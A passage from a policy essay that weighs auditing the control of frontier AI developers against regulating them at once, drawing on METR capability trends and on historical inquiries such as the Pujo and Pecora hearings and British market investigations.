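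Some sceptics of regulation also want to wait. The International Center for Law & Economics appeals to the "option value of information", meaning that a lawmaker who waits can use what everybody learns in the meantime. But the evidence it wants is of a market failure and of benefits from regulation that exceed the costs, and lawmakers could have both without knowing who controls OpenAI.

The practical reading has more support, though mostly from people who do not mention an audit. The AI Now Institute's *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium* warns that weak regulation can "legitimize the AI industry's behavior" and do as much harm as no regulation. *Misguided*, an article in Internet Policy Review, argues that regulators should shift their attention from AI to the environments in which companies produce it. The researchers who proposed an index of power in AI come closer to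 calling for an audit, since they think nobody can hold the powerful to account without first describing their power.

Ball and Ramakrishnan and some supporters of California's SB 53 value a first law partly for the information it would produce, so their positions fit the view that auditing and regulating can proceed in parallel.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, do not support the strict reading, though it is easy to think they do. They adapt the idea of technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that make every later change harder. Regulatory debt builds up when a government handles a new technology with laws written for other purposes. They argue that Congress never dealt properly with data brokers, cloud computing, search engines or app stores, and that AI companies now build on those markets and on the concentration,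 secrecy and surveillance that developed there.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want broader regulation, and their proposal doesn't require anyone to finish an audit first. They do not ask for a pause in new AI laws, although their comparison with technical debt would support one if taken literally. A programming team with too much debt has to stop adding features while it repairs the foundations. They accept that rules for a few frontier companies "may be necessary today" and want any such law to start reducing the debt at the same time. They propose a new expert agency responsible for safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

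### The case for auditing first

A law can make the wrong person responsible. Suppose Congress made a developer's board liable for every unsafe release. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an internal safety group at OpenAI makes recommendations, but chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though a committee of the foundation can still halt the release. At Anthropic, the trust chooses four of the seven directors and the founders' votes decide the other three. Yet Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, found no explicit rule in the prospectus that reserves the decision on a dangerous release for the board. Liability might therefore fall on directors who heard about the release afterwards.

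A poorly targeted law can also strengthen the companies it was supposed to restrain. The AI Now Institute is worried about a federal law that would require basic disclosures and stop states such as California from requiring more. The companies could comply cheaply and tell critics that the government already regulates them. After passing such a law, Congress might not want to return to the subject for years.

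An audit could also uncover influence that the text of a law does not show. Ramzanali and Lenhart mention a press report that Mark Zuckerberg described a national AI regulator as a flawed idea in a private call with President Trump. The public knows about the call only because someone told a journalist.

The argument that accountability requires knowing who holds power is strongest after something has gone wrong, when investigators need to know whom to question. It is a weaker reason to delay rules meant to prevent harm. A duty to report stolen model weights, for example, works no matter who owns the company. A law can also specify who is accountable. Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager for each important function and keep a "management responsibilities map" for the regulator. A similar rule would make each AI developer name the person who decides to start a training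 run, and could require it to list any outsider who can veto that decision.

### An audit needs a law behind it

An auditor without legal powers depends on the goodwill of the people under investigation. Besides gaps in the rules, Kwon and Casper describe a related problem with in-house models. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers a company, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. With an in-house model, the regulator needs facts such as the model's training compute and uses to show that the law applies, but it cannot demand those facts until it has shown this.

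Under the federal evaluation bill of September 2025, officials would first have to know which developers to ask for code and weights. New York's register partly solves this problem by making large developers identify themselves and renew their entries every two years, but it does not list their models.

An audit of power could run into the difficulty Kwon and Casper describe, though they were not writing about ownership. An investigator might need to see a contract to discover that an investor has a veto, but might need evidence of the veto to justify demanding the contract.

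However, the circularity is less of an obstacle than it sounds when there are only five to ten frontier developers, all well known. The FTC has already used its general powers to question three of them and their cloud partners, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. A supporter of auditing first could reply that a law compelling information is different from a law telling companies how to build AI. That is fair, but anyone who makes this reply has given up the strict reading, because companies would have binding duties before the audit began.

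Disclosure requirements can reveal some of what an audit would, as they did when Anthropic listed its shares. But it is still unclear who would stop a release at Anthropic, which is the kind of information these documents leave out. Private companies disclose even less, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, says this makes it "really hard to know how well a company is governed."

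Kwon and Casper suggest stronger duties for in-house models, such as continuous records of changes and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent them. An auditor could adapt both to examine who controls a developer. The developer might have to log each request from a backer to change a training run or a release date, and an executive who hid one could face a fine. The log would cost little to keep and, unlike a share register, would record how backers use their influence.

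### What 18 months could cost

A reasonable guess is that an audit of power would take 18 months, which is how long British competition authorities normally have for a full market investigation. AI could change a great deal in that time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure length by how long a skilled person needs for the task, and count a model as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

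The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in eighteen months, a 32-fold increase. By the time the auditors reported, the models would reach 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

The growth rate seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's earlier data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A 10 per cent error in the doubling time here would put the growth factor between about 23 and 47. The task lengths are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

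It is harder to know what a factor of 32 means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Ordinary work may also differ from METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on such tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the forecast lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

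Task length measures a model's capability, not its developer's power. A model that could work alone for five months might make its developer far more powerful if nobody else had one, but much less so if three rivals and DeepSeek released similar models. The calculation is therefore evidence of how much the technology might have changed by the time the first rules arrived, but not of who would have gained control in the meantime.

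Rapid change makes waiting more harmful, but it also makes a detailed rule written today more likely to be out of date in 2028. An audit's findings would become outdated too, as the FTC's figures on Google's investment in Anthropic did. This favours rules that do not depend on the details of current models, and an inquiry that reports in stages.

### What earlier inquiries led to

Governments have investigated concentrated economic power before. The dates below show how long some of the best-known inquiries took and how soon a related law or order followed.

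| Inquiry | Time from start to final report | Law or order | Time from start to law or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pujo inquiry, US House, 1912–13 | 9 months | Federal Reserve Act, 1913; Clayton Act, 1914 | 19 months; 29 months |
| Pecora hearings, US Senate, 1932–34 | 27 months | Securities Act and Banking Act, 1933; Securities Exchange Act, 1934 | About 15 months; 27 months |
| Temporary National Economic Committee, 1938–41 | 33 months | Little directly; one recommendation became law in 1950 | 12 years |
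| British airports investigation, 2007–09 | 24 months | Order to sell three airports | 24 months |
| British cloud investigation, 2023–25 | 22 months | None directly | None |

The Pujo inquiry is the closest precedent for an audit of power in AI, because it investigated who controlled American companies through money and credit. A subcommittee under Arsène Pujo held its first hearing on 16 May 1912, according to the House Committee on Banking and Currency's *Money Trust Investigation* (1912). The subcommittee found that the partners and directors of five New York banking houses, including J. P. Morgan & Co., held 341 directorships in 112 corporations worth about $22 billion.

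Legal limits also hindered the investigators. The Pujo Committee's *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913) records that banks refused to provide information, citing a federal statute that limited who could inspect them. The committee wanted Congress to amend the statute. The Federal Reserve Act, reproduced in *National banking under the Federal Reserve System*, allowed authorised committees of Congress to inspect banks, but only ten months after the investigators had reported.

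The Pujo inquiry often gets too much credit for the laws that followed. DocsTeach, a teaching site run by the US National Archives, attributes the Clayton Act, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Reserve to it. But Congress had been studying banking reform since the panic of 1907, and a second subcommittee, under Carter Glass, was drafting what became the Federal Reserve Act while Pujo's was still questioning bankers. Mises Daily's *Origins of the Federal Reserve* (1999), a libertarian essay hostile to the central bank, places the act in a wave of reform that began around 1900. The essay's ideology is no reason to doubt that chronology.

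The link to the Clayton Act is stronger, since the act restricted the shared directorships that the inquiry had exposed. LSE Business Review's *The interlock between company boards and investment banks in the early 1900s* (2017) says the investigation "ultimately" led to the act. But President Wilson had campaigned in 1912 on stronger antitrust law, so Congress would probably have passed some antitrust act anyway, and the inquiry's clearest contribution was to the act's rules on directors.

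Pujo's own proposals did worse. *Money Trust Does Exist*, a newspaper report from March 1913, describes two bills attached to the findings. One would have barred stock exchanges from the mails unless they complied with federal regulations, but Congress did not regulate the exchanges until 1934. Even without a law, the publicity led Morgan's partners to give up a number of directorships in early 1914.

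Section 10 of the Clayton Act provides the most awkward evidence for people who want an audit first. It banned investment bankers from the boards of railways whose bonds and shares they sold to the public. Congress kept postponing the ban until Wilson vetoed another delay, and it took effect in 1921. *Investment Banks as Corporate Monitors in the Early 20th Century United States* (Frydman and Hilt, 2014) compares railways that had depended heavily on such bankers in 1913 with those that had not. After 1921 the dependent railways invested less, by an amount equal to 28 per cent of the average investment rate in 1920. They also borrowed less, paid slightly more interest and lost some of their market value.

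Frydman and Hilt found no such effect among industrial companies, which had similar ties to bankers but were exempt from section 10. They conclude that the bankers had been useful monitors who made other investors more willing to lend. The study does not measure every benefit of reducing the bankers' political or economic influence. Still, Congress knew quite accurately who sat on which board, but its rule seems to have harmed the companies Congress wanted to protect. An audit that mapped every backer's influence over Anthropic could lead to the same mistake if nobody asked how that influence affected the company.

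The Pecora hearings began with a weak mandate. According to the National Archives guide to Senate records, the Senate set up the inquiry into stock exchange practices on 4 March 1932, the committee fired its first two lawyers, and a third resigned when it refused him broad subpoena powers. Ferdinand Pecora took over in January 1933. He showed that National City Bank had sold the public risky bonds without disclosing what it knew about them, and that J. P. Morgan & Co. had offered cheap shares to a list of influential people. The head of National City resigned within days of testifying.

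Congress passed the Securities Act and the Banking Act, which separated commercial from investment banking, about a year before Pecora's committee issued its final report. Michael Perino's history of the hearings, *The Hellhound of Wall Street* (2010), gives them much of the credit for the reforms. They plainly helped to turn the public against the bankers. But before Pecora questioned any witnesses, thousands of banks had failed, Franklin Roosevelt had won the presidency on promises of reform, and the Senate had passed a version of the banking bill. Pecora's influence on the securities laws is therefore more plausible than his influence on the separation of banks.

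Vivid testimony can also mislead. The economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan found in 1994 that securities sold by banks' own affiliates in the 1920s had defaulted less often than comparable ones sold by independent investment banks. Pecora had exposed real misconduct at National City, but the bank was not typical. An AI inquiry that focused on one developer's most shocking emails could mislead Congress in the same way.

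The Temporary National Economic Committee is the best example of studying an economy thoroughly before deciding what to do. In June 1938 Congress told it to examine the "concentration of economic power in, and financial control over, production and distribution", a phrase repeated in the title of a final report (Temporary National Economic Committee, 1941). Its members came from Congress and government agencies, so it had plenty of expertise and legal power. One of its many studies found that about 140 of the 200 largest nonfinancial companies had an owner or group of owners with enough shares to exercise some control.

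Very little happened as a result. The committee recommended, among other things, closing a loophole that let companies avoid merger law by buying a competitor's assets instead of its shares. Congress closed it in 1950, but the FTC had been asking for the change since the 1920s. Raymond Moley, a former adviser to Roosevelt, thought the president had ordered the inquiry because he could not decide what to do about monopoly. By the time the committee reported in March 1941, the government needed large companies to make weapons.

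One disappointing inquiry doesn't prove that auditing first always fails, especially when that inquiry had to report on the eve of a world war. But an AI inquiry could fail in a similar way. A government that depends on a few developers for its defence may no longer want to weaken them by the time a long inquiry ends, and politicians who don't want to choose can delay the decision by asking for another study.

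British market investigations are meant to avoid this problem by combining the inquiry with the remedy. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the competition authority can demand documents from every important company in a market without accusing any of them of breaking the law. If it finds that something about the market harms competition, it has to decide what to do, and it can order companies to change their conduct or sell businesses. Investigations usually have a limit of 18 months, which can be extended to 24.

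The airports case shows what the procedure can achieve. Investigators found that one company, BAA, prevented competition between airports by owning all the main ones in London and the two largest in lowland Scotland. In 2009 they ordered it to sell Gatwick, Stansted and either Edinburgh or Glasgow. BAA fought the decision in court and sold the last of the three airports in 2013. The inquiry clearly caused the sales, because it ordered them. But it could do so only under a law that Parliament had passed five years before the investigation began.

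The cloud case was less successful and is much closer to AI. After a 22-month inquiry, the authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider each year. It had the power to act but imposed no remedy of its own. Instead, it recommended considering the two companies for special duties under a newer law on digital markets, which requires a further investigation.

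### Leaving room to correct a first law

In the Pujo and Pecora cases, lawmakers drafted rules while investigators were still at work. This supports auditing and regulating at the same time, but only if legislators will correct a rough first law once they know more. If they won't, waiting for the audit might be better.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a rough law would prevent 6 units of harm a month, a well-aimed one would prevent 10, and an audit would take 18 months. Over five years the results would be:

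| What Congress does | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| Waits for the audit, then passes the well-aimed law at once | 42 × 10 = 420 |
| Passes the rough law now and never improves it | 60 × 6 = 360 |
| Passes the rough law now and replaces it after the audit | 18 × 6 + 42 × 10 = 528 |

If the chance of replacing the rough law is *p*, acting now prevents 360 + 168*p* units on average. That is more than the 420 prevented by waiting when *p* is above about 36 per cent, even if a law is certain to follow the audit. But Congress may do nothing with the audit, as it mostly did in 1941. If the chance of a law after the audit were only 80 per cent, waiting would prevent 336 units on average, fewer than the 360 prevented by a rough law that is never replaced.

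The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the rough law doing some good. A federal law that cancelled stronger state rules might do more harm than no new law. The critics would then be right to prefer waiting. A light duty to register, report incidents and disclose contracts is much less likely to do harm, and it would give the auditors some of the documents they needed.

Lawmakers can make correction more likely by setting a date for it. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends expiry dates and compulsory reviews for AI regulations, mainly so that outdated rules do not last. Critics of the industry could use an expiry date to prompt a correction, by making a first law expire six months after the audit is due. But companies that disliked the law would then only have to block its renewal. Congress could instead make the duties on developers permanent and exempt their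 backers temporarily. Amazon, Google and other large investors would then come under the law automatically unless the audit persuaded Congress to leave them out.
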